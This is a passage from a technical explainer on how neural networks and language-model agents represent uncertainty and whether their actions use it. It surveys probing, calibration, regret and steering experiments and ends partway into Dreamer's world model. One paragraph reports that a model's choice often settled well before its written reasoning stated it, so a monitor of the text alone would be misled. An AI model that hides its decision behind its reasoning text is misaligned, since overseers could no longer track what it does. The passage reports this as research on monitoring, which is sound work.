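Here $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the robot's update rule without the actions.

One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point has to work out which of the three comes next:

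| Tokens seen | Belief that the next token is the fixed 0 | the fixed 1 | the random bit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The histories "0, 1" and "1, 0" give the same odds for the next token but different beliefs. Suppose the next token is 0 in both cases. After "0, 1", that 0 was the random bit, so another 0 must follow, whereas after "1, 0" it was the fixed 0, so a 1 must follow. A network that stored only the odds of the next token could not tell these cases apart. Training on next-token prediction therefore rewards keeping more of the belief than the current prediction requires.

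With three hidden states, each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty, and the centre stands for equal odds. The general name for this shape is a simplex, and it gains a dimension with each extra state. Shai and colleagues looked for it in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each token position to which every layer adds its results. They fitted a linear map from the activations $a$ to the exact beliefs $b$:

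$$b \approx Wa + c$$

On a process with three states and three tokens, the exact beliefs form a fractal pattern in the triangle. The map recovered this pattern closely from the 64 numbers at each position. It still did so when the researchers fitted it on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. Its error fell as the network trained. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

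In this process, similar beliefs also give similar next-token probabilities, so the result could not show which of the two the network stored. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that were not needed to predict the next token.

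These beliefs did not appear in any single layer. The researchers recovered them only by combining the activations of all layers. Someone who had probed just the final layer would have concluded that the network had lost the beliefs. The paper explains that the network need not keep two beliefs distinct just before it produces its output if they give the same next-token odds.

A failed linear probe is also weak evidence of collapse because a transformer can predict this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The paper cites one with hand-set weights that does this.

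### Beliefs about several things at once

Most agents have to keep track of several hidden facts, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Five facts with three possible values each have 243 combinations, so a full belief needs 242 numbers. A separate belief about each fact needs only two numbers, or 10 in total for all five.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transformer learns separate beliefs about hidden processes or one joint belief about all of them. Each token in the training data combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes, but nothing in the data identified these processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's activations. The researchers had calculated that separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions for this and a full joint belief would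 need 135. The network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint belief, but a network with 480, enough for either, gave similar results.

Keeping a separate belief about each fact loses the correlations between facts, unless the facts are independent given the observations. In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, exactly one of the two side lanes is blocked. A car with separate beliefs would correctly give each lane a 50 percent chance of being blocked. But if it then saw that the left lane was blocked, it would still put the right lane at 50 percent, even though the right lane must be clear. A probe that reads the belief about each lane separately would show no error before the car saw either lane. To detect the loss, researchers have to fit the probe to the probabilities of the combinations, such as left blocked and right clear.

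The 2026 experiments suggest that transformers tend towards this kind of loss. The researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. At every noise level, the networks first settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. But when the noise affected 20 percent of tokens, they stayed close to the number of dimensions needed for separate beliefs. This is only indirect evidence that the correlations were lost, because the remaining 5 percent of the variance could still hold some of them.

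*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to two processes that each take the other's output as input. A transformer learned to predict the combined sequence, and a linear probe recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992 on held-out data. The fit improved substantially during training, and swapping the order of the processes gave similar results.

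They also trained networks that received the outputs of only one of the two processes, which is closer to what an agent with a partial view receives. The beliefs about the two processes then no longer separate, and the exact belief needs about 22 dimensions instead of 8. These networks' activations needed 27 dimensions on average to explain 95 percent of the variance, compared with 16 for networks that received both outputs. The number rose in all ten comparisons, though it varied widely between runs.

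### Recurrent networks and agents that act

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries forward a fixed-size internal state, so unlike a transformer, it can't look back at earlier observations. Shai and colleagues repeated their 2026 experiment on two kinds of recurrent network. Linear maps again recovered all five beliefs. The activations matched separate beliefs better than a joint one, though less clearly in wider networks.

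All these networks learned to predict tokens rather than choose actions for a reward. Reinforcement learning gives an agent less reason to keep a full belief. With no limit on listening, the robot's best policy is to open a door as soon as one side leads by two growls. It never reaches a lead of three, so its reward does not depend on representing a belief of 0.995 differently from one of 0.97. If researchers feed it a third growl, a probe might fail to tell these beliefs apart, but that failure would be harmless. A more useful test for an agent trained on reward uses histories from its own behaviour and focuses on beliefs on either side of a break-even point.

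Games with hidden information are closer to real decisions. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on more than two million simulated hands of six-player poker and probed it for two quantities. The first was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, which the visible cards determine. A linear probe identified the rank correctly about 80 percent of the time, and a two-layer neural network about 98 percent. The second was equity, a player's expected share of the pot given that the other players' cards are hidden. The two-layer probe's predictions of equity had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulation, which corresponds to about 35 percent of the variance.

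Equity is a single number, so it carries much less information than a belief about the opponents' cards. An equity of 0.5 can mean an even chance of winning or losing the whole pot, or a certain tie. A probe could therefore read equity perfectly from a network that no longer distinguishes these two cases.

Both quantities were also easiest to read in the earliest layers, which are closest to the input. A two-layer probe may be able to work out a hand's rank from the cards themselves, and the paper's main results include no comparison with an untrained network. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that such a network represents the strength of a hand. It doesn't test whether an agent that plays poker keeps a belief about its opponents, because the transformer predicted records of other players' hands and did not play.

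*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies language models in several games and compares what probes read from their activations with the answers the models give when asked. It scores estimates of an opponent's strategy, which is a distribution over actions, by total variation distance. For an opponent's secret card, it uses accuracy, which is a weaker test because naming the most likely card is enough to do well.

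### Confidence at intermediate layers

For open-ended tasks, no one can compute the exact belief. The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief about anything as complex as natural language would not fit in the residual stream. If so, a network would have to compress the belief, and no one knows which parts it would keep.

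Experiments on large pretrained models have to use weaker tests. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lay around a loop, and distances along it correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's output distributions. The model's internal states therefore vary with how it spreads probability across the answers. But the text of each question determines the one right answer, so any probability on other days reflects the model's own errors rather than a missing observation.

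A more practical test is to measure calibration at each layer. Zhou and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions in many languages. They applied the model's output layer to the activations at each layer and recorded the probability assigned to the model's final answer. Because they used the same answer at every layer, its correctness stayed fixed and only the confidence could change.

Their results for two models on one benchmark show what an intermediate layer can add. The ranking score in the table, also used in the wine test, is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Isotonic regression is a standard recalibration method that changes the confidence values without reversing their order.

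| Source of confidence | LLaMA3 calibration error (%) | LLaMA3 ranking score | Aya calibration error (%) | Aya ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4 | 0.64 | 24.4 | 0.68 |
| Final layer with isotonic regression | 20.2 | 0.63 | 9.2 | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 14.3 | 0.71 | 17.6 | 0.67 |
| Average of all layers better calibrated than the final one | 11.8 | 0.74 | 13.1 | 0.69 |
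| Layers chosen separately for each language | 6.0 | 0.73 | 11.4 | 0.68 |

In LLaMA3, the ranking score rises from 0.64 to 0.71 when confidence is read from the best single layer instead of the final one. Recalibrating the final layer could not have produced this gain, so the earlier layer must contain information about correctness that is missing from the final confidence. In Aya, the ranking score barely changes, and recalibrating the final layer works better than switching to another single layer. Aya's final layer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones about as well as its earlier layers do, but its probabilities are too high.

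The two models are also miscalibrated in opposite directions. Aya was overconfident, as one would expect after a collapse, with an average confidence of 76.9 percent and an accuracy of 48.8 percent. LLaMA3 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 36.0 percent and an accuracy of 43.2 percent. Calibration error measures only the size of the mismatch, so engineers should compare average confidence with accuracy before they look for lost uncertainty.

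Choosing layers separately for each language gave the lowest error in the table for LLaMA3 but not for Aya. Combining this with isotonic regression gave the lowest errors for both models, 3.1 percent for LLaMA3 and 3.5 percent for Aya. But choosing layers this way requires knowing the language and having test questions in it. It can also raise the error in English. On school mathematics problems that LLaMA3 answered in free text, it cut the average error in other languages from 38.4 to 19.3 percent but raised the English error from 14.8 to 18.1 percent.

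Low confidence at an early layer may mean only that the network has not finished its computation. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) followed six language models as they processed about a thousand texts each. For each text, at each layer, it counted how many other texts' final internal states were closer to the text's current state than its own final state was. This count generally fell in later layers. The paper does not treat the count as a calibrated probability. An intermediate layer's confidence likewise needs checking against actual results before an agent relies on it.

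### Using the layers to decide whether to act

In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani and colleagues treat the changes between a model's layers as evidence about whether a command to a software tool is correct. They suggest that a command that forms gradually over the later layers may deserve more trust than one that changes sharply at the end, even if the model gives both the same final probability.

To measure this in a model with 32 layers, they apply the output layer to each of the first 31 layers and decode a draft of the command from each. The drafts from early layers look like random characters, and later ones increasingly resemble the final command. A separate language model scores how similar each draft is to the final command. The classifier uses these 31 scores and the model's own probability for the command to estimate whether the command is correct. In the main experiments, the researchers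 trained the classifier on 1,500 commands for 50 tools and tested it on another 750.

The agent then compares this estimate with a threshold that depends on the stakes. If a correct command earns 1, a wrong one has a penalty of $k$ and doing nothing earns 0, the agent should run the command when

$$\hat p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 9$, the threshold is 0.9. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 then lost an average of 0.323 per command when it relied on its raw probability. It earned 0, the same as never acting, with either of two recalibrated versions of that probability, and 0.024 with the classifier. The classifier's gain was small but statistically significant for this model and for Llama 3.1. The smallest of the three models tested earned 0.013 with the classifier, which could have been due to chance.

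The model's own probability was still the most useful input to the classifier. In the version that performed best, it was about three times as important as any of the similarity scores. Similarity scores from the second half of the layers helped more than those from the first half. When the researchers left a tool out of the classifier's training data, its decisions about that tool were only about as good as those based on the recalibrated probabilities. All these results come from one dataset of simulated requests, which counts a command as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

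The evidence in the earlier layers improved these decisions because an outside classifier used it to control whether the command ran. The language models wrote the wrong commands even though their activations contained the same evidence.

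## Test whether the agent's action uses the uncertainty it holds

An agent may hold a good belief in its activations and still act on something else. Comparing its action with the best action under that belief can reveal this. Okcu and colleagues made this comparison for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small maze drawn in text.

### Avoidable and unavoidable regret

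The regret of an action is the amount by which it falls short of the best action in the same state. If the state is uncertain, one averages the regret of action $a$ over the belief:

$$\Delta = \sum_s b(s)\,\bigl[\max_{a'} U(s,a') - U(s,a)\bigr]$$

Adding and subtracting the value of the best single action under the belief splits this into two parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\max_{a'}\sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a') - \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a)}_{\text{belief-action gap}} \;+\; I(b)$$

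The agent can avoid the first part by taking the best action under its belief, but avoiding the second part, the value of perfect state information, requires learning the state.

Suppose the robot's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and it can only open the right-hand door or leave.

| Action | Tiger left (0.85) | Tiger right (0.15) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open right door | 10 | −100 | −6.5 |
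| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever is best in the true state | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |

A robot that opens the door has an expected regret of 15. Of this, 8.5 is the value of information (it was 10 when the left-hand door was also available), and 6.5 is the belief-action gap, because leaving was the better choice. A robot that leaves still has an expected regret of 8.5, but its belief-action gap is zero. High regret alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has ignored its uncertainty.

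### The measurement in a maze

In a 9 by 9 maze with walls, the model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it was carrying the key, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four moves. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move at each step before writing any reasoning.

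The agent's beliefs were estimated with probes for its position, the key and the door. One set of probes was trained on the activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, and another on the activations at the last three tokens of the reasoning. Multiplying the probes' probabilities gave a belief over the maze's 142 possible states.

The value estimates come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences that would explain an agent's choices. In the model, each state has a value $g$, and the probability of moving to a state is proportional to its $e^g$. A move to a state worth 1 more is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The fitting procedure adjusts the values to make the observed moves as probable as possible.

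| Average | All steps, before reasoning | All steps, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The "new states" are 762 steps in states the researchers left out when training the probes. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across the possible states. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as their notation suggests, the average entropies over all steps correspond to an even spread over about 4.5 states before reasoning and 8 after.

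At face value, the model's moves agreed better with its belief after reasoning, even though the belief had become vaguer. Most of this improvement doesn't show up in total regret because, on new states, the rise in the value of information cancelled about three quarters of the fall in the gap.

### A weaker probe could produce the same pattern

The model received the whole grid as input, so the correct belief put all its probability on one state, and the value of perfect state information should have been zero. The measured values come from errors, either in how the model interpreted the grid or in how the probes decoded the model's belief. They cannot show how an agent handles facts it cannot observe.

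The probes became less accurate after reasoning. On new states, the position probe identified the agent's exact cell 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after it. A random guess among the 39 open cells would be right 2.6 percent of the time. The drop does not necessarily mean the model lost track of its position, because the last tokens of the reasoning may mainly carry information about the upcoming answer, and a transformer can still attend to the grid in its prompt. When the researchers asked the model about 15 of the states in a separate query, it correctly reported every blocked direction, while the probes made mistakes both before and after reasoning.

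The two-door example shows how a weaker probe can change the split. Suppose a robot holds a belief of 0.97 but leaves instead of opening the right-hand door, which would be worth 6.7.

| Belief that the probe reads | Expected regret | Belief-action gap | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (correct reading) | 9.7 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.85 (blurred reading) | 8.5 | 0 | 8.5 |

The robot and its action are the same in both rows, but the blurred reading lowers the gap and raises both the value of information and the entropy. Okcu and colleagues found the same pattern.

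The gap also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, on the 2,465 steps where every probe was correct both before and after reasoning. The weaker probe could still explain this drop, because few of these steps involve new states. The position probe was right on only 13.1 percent of new states after reasoning, so no more than about 100 of the steps can involve them. The rest, at least about 96 percent, involve states from the probes' training data, which the probes may have memorised. Even on these 2,465 steps, the entropy of the decoded belief rose from 1.106 to 1.811.

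Part of the fall in the gap may reflect a better fit of the inferred values. The fitting procedure chooses values that make the model's own moves look good, so a value model that fits better will tend to show a smaller gap. The researchers fitted one value model to the moves made before reasoning and another to the moves made after it. On held-out states, the first predicted 29.2 percent of the moves and the second predicted 45.2 percent, where a random guess would get 25 percent.

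A related check gives firmer evidence that the agent had useful information it did not act on. In a separate four-room maze, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the optimal moves instead of the agent's own, and the value model's accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. The agent's activations therefore contained enough information to identify good moves, though the fitted model may have done some of the processing needed to extract it.

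When a task's probabilities and payoffs are known, the test needs neither probes nor inferred values. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) computes regret under the correct belief given the evidence, then separates the loss due to an inaccurate belief from the loss due to an action that does not follow from the belief. Suppose the correct belief is 0.85 and the robot opens the right-hand door, losing 6.5. The whole loss comes from bad calibration if the robot reports a belief of 0.97, and from the policy if it reports 0.85.

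### When the agent commits to a move

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model reached each choice. In 95 runs with 1,276 decisions, they cut off its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, made it answer at once and recorded the probability of each move. They define commitment as the point after which the most probable move never changes. The median decision reached this point 49 percent of the way through the reasoning, and the most probable move changed six times on average before then.

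The model usually committed to a move well before its text stated a choice. In 753 decisions, the text had an identifiable sentence that settled on the final move. The forced answers had stabilised before that sentence in nearly all of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens, so someone who monitored only the text would often think the choice was still open. But an observer can identify the commitment point only in hindsight, because even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the model had an 8.9 percent chance of later switching away from its current preference.

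For 45 decisions, the researchers also asked the model after each sentence of reasoning about the key, the door and any walls in the four neighbouring cells. The average entropy of its answers fell from 0.392 bits before commitment to 0.336 bits afterwards. For a single yes-or-no question, this is roughly a rise in confidence from 92 to 94 percent. Accuracy was 82.8 percent before and 83.0 percent after, so the answers became slightly more certain but hardly more correct.

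The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did at least one of the six answers also change between correct and incorrect. In 66 of the 161 switches from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers remained correct, so a mistake about these six facts cannot explain these 66 switches. However, the questions left out some information the model needed to choose a route, such as the direction of the goal.

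The answers were still somewhat useful as a warning. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict whether an optimal preference would turn into a worse one within the next three sentences. A predictor based on the model's progress and its action probabilities scored 0.273, and adding the answers raised the score to 0.334. Random ranking would score 0.066.

### Edit the reasoning or the activations

Okcu and colleagues tested what causes the action by giving the model the prompt from one decision and the start of its reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move it had originally chosen with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen with that prompt.

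A single sentence could have a similar effect. The researchers added a claim that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second most likely move was the correct one. The model switched to the suggested move every time when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6 percent of cases.

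The written reasoning therefore influences the move, even when it does not match the grid in the prompt. But these edits changed what the text described or recommended, not how much certainty it expressed. One could test whether the model uses uncertainty expressed in its reasoning by replacing "the door is open" with "the door may be open" and changing nothing else.

The researchers then edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. A readout from these tokens predicted how decided the model was with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on reasoning length. But most edits to these activations gave little control over the model's move.

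| Edit to the window | Share of cases that changed to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copy a few dimensions from another decision | 0% |
| Copy all activations in the window from another decision | 20.8% |

This does not show that the model ignores what the window contains. The researchers had no edit known to work on this model, so they may have chosen the wrong kind. The window also covers at most 12 tokens of reasoning whose median length was 1,480 tokens, and the model can still read the rest.

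Editing a model's activations to change its confidence has had more effect in a simpler task. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemma 3 27B four-option questions with a fifth option to abstain. They averaged its activations on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average for questions where this preference was weak. Adding the difference to the activations on 500 other questions cut abstention to 7.0 percent, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5 percent.

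Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of this effect to a shift in confidence and about a quarter to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstain option. In this experiment the model abstained exactly when that option was the most probable, so the measure overlaps with the outcome it is supposed to explain.

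The GPT-4o results avoid this problem because the model's confidence was measured before it was offered the option to abstain. That earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. At about 77 percent confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. This is good evidence that abstention is related to confidence in a quiz, where the model makes one choice per question. An agent in a longer task must also decide whether to gather more evidence.

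### Vary only the ambiguity

A simpler test, which needs no access to activations, is to give the agent pairs of situations that have the same best guess but different odds, and check whether it is more cautious when the odds are closer to even. For the robot, the best guess is "left" after either one or two growls on the left, but it should open the right-hand door only after two.

1. Choose two beliefs with the same most probable state, one on each side of the break-even point.
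2. Keep the payoffs, the available actions and the length and style of the evidence the same.
3. Offer at least one cautious action, such as slowing down, asking or looking again.
4. Add a control pair in which every likely state calls for the same action, so that extra caution has no benefit.
5. Run each situation many times and compare how often the agent takes the cautious action.
6. In separate runs, ask the agent for the probability of its best guess.

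An agent that acts only on its best guess will behave the same way in both situations. Its stated probabilities then help locate the fault.

| Stated probability changes | Action changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The agent uses its uncertainty, though perhaps with the wrong threshold |
| yes | no | The policy ignores the uncertainty |
| no | no | The agent lost the uncertainty before it reached the policy |
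| no | yes | The agent responds to some other cue, or its report misses what its activations hold |

The test can also be used on people. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 participants how they would respond to requests such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. On a scale of 0 to 100, the rating for asking a question rose by about 20 points when there were two possibilities instead of one, and did not rise further with three. The rating for acting directly fell by 26 points with two possibilities and by another 8 with three. People were also somewhat more inclined to ask when a mistake would have worse consequences. The possibilities were equally likely, so there was no favoured guess for the experiment to hold fixed while it varied the uncertainty.

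In another of their experiments, participants chose how a bartender should answer a customer who asks what drinks there are. When the menu was long, participants asked about the customer's preference more often if they were unsure of it, but with a short menu they tended to list every drink instead. So uncertainty made asking worthwhile only when listing everything took some effort.

*AmbiK* (2025) provides 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that could be used to test robots. In one pair, one instruction tells the robot to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" and the other says only "a mug". A tester would still have to check that both versions lead to the same best guess, and that choosing the wrong mug matters.

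*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) comes closest to running this test on recent language models. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to launch a system immediately or inspect safety evidence first. The prompt gave a 10, 40 or 70 percent chance that an inspection would find a problem, and Tafveez also varied the problem's severity and the cost of inspecting. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and cancelling earned 0.

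As the probability of a problem rose from 10 to 70 percent, the inspection rate rose from 60 to 74 percent for GPT-5.5, from 60 to 81 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 40 to 53 percent for o3. Opus 4.8 inspected almost every time. The best guess is "no problem" at both 10 and 40 percent, but "problem" at 70. Since o3 inspected slightly more often at 40 percent than at 70, its whole increase came between 10 and 40 percent, where the best guess didn't change, so o3 at least was not acting on its best guess alone.

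Tafveez regards the effect of probability as weak because severity had a much larger effect, raising o3's inspection rate from 15 to 89 percent. Whether the models responded too little to probability depends on which problems would cause a failure. If every problem did, inspecting would save 150 points with probability $p$, so it would be worth 15 points on average at a probability of 10 percent and 105 at 70 percent. With inspection costs of 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, the ideal agent would inspect at two of the four costs when the probability is 10 percent and at all four when it is 70 percent, a rise of 50 percentage points. But if only the two higher levels of severity led to failure, the ideal rise would be 25 percentage points, close to the 21 observed for Sonnet 4.6.

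Tafveez also changed one factor at a time in cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Raising the probability to 70 percent led o3 to inspect in 9 percent of these cases, GPT-5.5 in 19 percent, Sonnet 4.6 in 30 percent and Opus 4.8 in 66 percent. Removing the cost led every model to inspect in at least 91 percent of cases. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the higher probability in more than 90 percent of its explanations, so an agent's explanation is poor evidence that a probability affected its choice.

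A tester can also hold the belief fixed and raise the penalty for a mistake. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) did this with question answering and found that models departed further from the best policy as the penalty grew.

Tafveez's prompts state the probability, so the models did not have to infer it from evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tests that inference with four buttons. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others show it 50 percent of the time. The agent presses buttons for a fixed number of rounds and then names the unusual one. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor choices of which button to press by only 3.0. A model may therefore be better at drawing conclusions from evidence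 than at choosing what to examine. Because the number of rounds is fixed, the experiment does not test whether an agent can decide when to stop looking, as the tiger problem does.

The two situations in a pair should also match in style, because the look of the evidence can change an agent's behaviour. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models about price movements that are close to a coin flip. Adding a panel of market indicators raised the share of responses that gave a forecast, instead of searching or declining, from 6.5 to 54.0 percent, although the stated probabilities barely moved. In a separate comparison, the share was 24.5 percent without a panel, 37.6 percent with a real panel and 36.8 percent with an invented one. Most of these forecasts were not overconfident in themselves, since even with the full panel only 7.5 percent of responses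 gave a probability at least 15 points from even odds.

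## Keep uncertainty in recurrent states and world models

If tests show that a policy does not receive or use the agent's uncertainty, designers can change what the policy receives. They can rarely give it an exact belief state, because the agent has to learn how its world works from experience. Several learned substitutes exist, and they differ in what they can represent.

### Four ways to inform a policy

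One option is to give the policy the mean and variance of a learned distribution. VariBAD, a method from 2020, does this for agents that face a slightly different task in each episode, such as walking to a goal whose location they must discover. A recurrent network reads the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a normal distribution over a few hidden numbers that describe the task. A second network predicts the episode's rewards and state changes from those numbers, and its errors train both networks. The policy receives this mean and variance along with the current state, and it learns from reward.

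One hidden number would be enough for the two-door problem. Suppose the second network treats positive values as "tiger on the left". A mean of 1.04 and a variance of 1 then put 85 percent of the probability on the left, while the same mean with a variance of 0.3 puts 97 percent there. A policy that received only the mean could not tell these cases apart, although the robot should leave at 85 percent and open the right-hand door at 97. But the recurrent network could also express 97 percent by raising the mean to 1.88 and keeping the variance at 1. The policy would then need only the mean, so removing the variance from its input may or may not do harm.

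A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot describe the corridor obstacle's position in metres when the obstacle could be on either side. It can describe that uncertainty in a learned space where positive values mean left and negative values mean right, as in the door example.

Another option is a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of weighted samples, or particles. At each step the filter moves every particle according to a model of how the world changes, then raises the weights of particles that fit the new observation. It also replaces particles of very low weight with copies of higher-weight ones. In the learned version, neural networks trained on prediction, reward or both supply the model and the weights. The policy usually receives a fixed-length summary of the particles, such as weighted averages of several learned features.

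Particles can represent any number of peaks, but they can miss rare possibilities. If there is a 5 percent chance of a pedestrian behind a lorry, 30 independent samples will include no pedestrian 21 percent of the time. In the earlier driving example, where the car should brake for a risk of 1 in 1,000, even 1,000 samples would miss a risk of that size 37 percent of the time. The summary can also lose information, for example if it contains only the average position.

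Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, instead train a network to carry out the belief update itself. Their system has three parts that learn in turn:

1. A world model learns a simplified version of the environment, with its own hidden states.
2. A belief network takes the previous belief, the action and the new observation, and outputs the next belief. Training pushes its output towards what Bayes' rule would give in the simplified environment.
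3. The policy learns from reward, with the parameters of the current belief as its input.

The beliefs can have complicated shapes because the network builds them with a normalising flow, a chain of reversible functions that reshapes a simple distribution. Avalos and colleagues contrast this with FORBES, an earlier method that also used normalising flows but reduced the belief to sampled states before passing it to the policy.

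Their method needs the true state during training, which a simulator or extra laboratory sensors can supply. It guarantees that the learned beliefs are suitable for learning the optimal value function, subject to how well its parts have learned. The guarantee concerns the quality of the approximation, so it offers little protection when the world model has merged two states that require different actions.

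The simplest option is to give the policy the whole internal state of an ordinary recurrent network. No part of that state has to represent a probability. Such networks can learn beliefs when they train on prediction, as the probing experiments showed, but Avalos and colleagues point out that compressing a history this way can lose information the policy needs.

| Method | What the policy receives | Training | What it cannot express |
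|---|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | mean and variance of a few hidden numbers, plus the current state | prediction of rewards and state changes; reward for the policy | separate peaks in the space of hidden numbers |
| Particle filter | a summary of weighted samples | prediction, reward or both | possibilities that no particle covers, or that the summary omits |
| Wasserstein Believer | parameters of a flexible distribution | agreement with Bayes' rule in a learned model, using true states | differences that the learned model has merged |
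| Ordinary recurrent state | all its activations | reward, sometimes with prediction | nothing in principle, up to its size, but no objective may require a belief |

### Does the policy need a separate uncertainty input?

In April 2026, Xiao compared policies with and without an explicit uncertainty input on a small "stop-or-guess" task. Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1. At every step the agent sees the label plus random noise, and it can guess the label or wait for another observation. The reward is +1 for a correct guess, −1 for a wrong guess, and −0.05 for each wait.

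The amount of noise is also hidden and varies between episodes, with a standard deviation from 0.3 to 1.2. It determines how much the agent can learn about the label from an observation. If the agent sees 0.5 and the noise is 0.3, the label is almost certainly +1, because −1 would be five standard deviations away. If the noise is 1.2, the probability of +1 is only 0.67. An agent can estimate the noise from how widely its observations scatter.

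One policy received an ordinary recurrent summary of the evidence, another received a running mean and a running measure of uncertainty, and a third received only the latest observation. After training, Xiao also tested all three with noise between 1.2 and 1.8, which was harder than anything in training.

| Policy | Average return, training noise | Noisiest training episodes | Harder noise |
|---|---|---|---|
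| Latest observation only | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.809 ± 0.018 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| Ordinary recurrent summary | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.820 ± 0.021 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| Explicit uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.822 ± 0.030 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

Xiao's experiment shows no reliable gain from the explicit uncertainty input, although Xiao concludes that it is most useful when the noise is hardest. The results come from three training runs per policy, and the error ranges overlap in every column. If those ranges are standard deviations between runs, the standard error of the difference under harder noise is about 0.011, larger than the difference of 0.007.

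It doesn't show that such an input is useless either, because the task hardly requires memory. The policy that saw only the latest observation scored just 0.015 less than the best policy, perhaps because it could wait for an unusually clear observation and then guess. The ordinary summary may also have carried some information about confidence. A running total of the observations, for example, tends to move further from zero as evidence builds.

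Xiao also tried training the explicit version to match the correct belief, computed in the simulator. This lowered its return under harder noise from 0.650 to 0.634 and raised its calibration error from 0.160 to 0.170. These differences are also small, but they provide no evidence that supervising the belief directly helps when conditions change.

### The recurrent state-space model in Dreamer

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and then train their policy mostly on imagined experience. Its world model, the recurrent state-space model, splits the agent's internal state into a deterministic part $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$:

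$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\text{with an observation: } z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \qquad\qquad \text{without one: } z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

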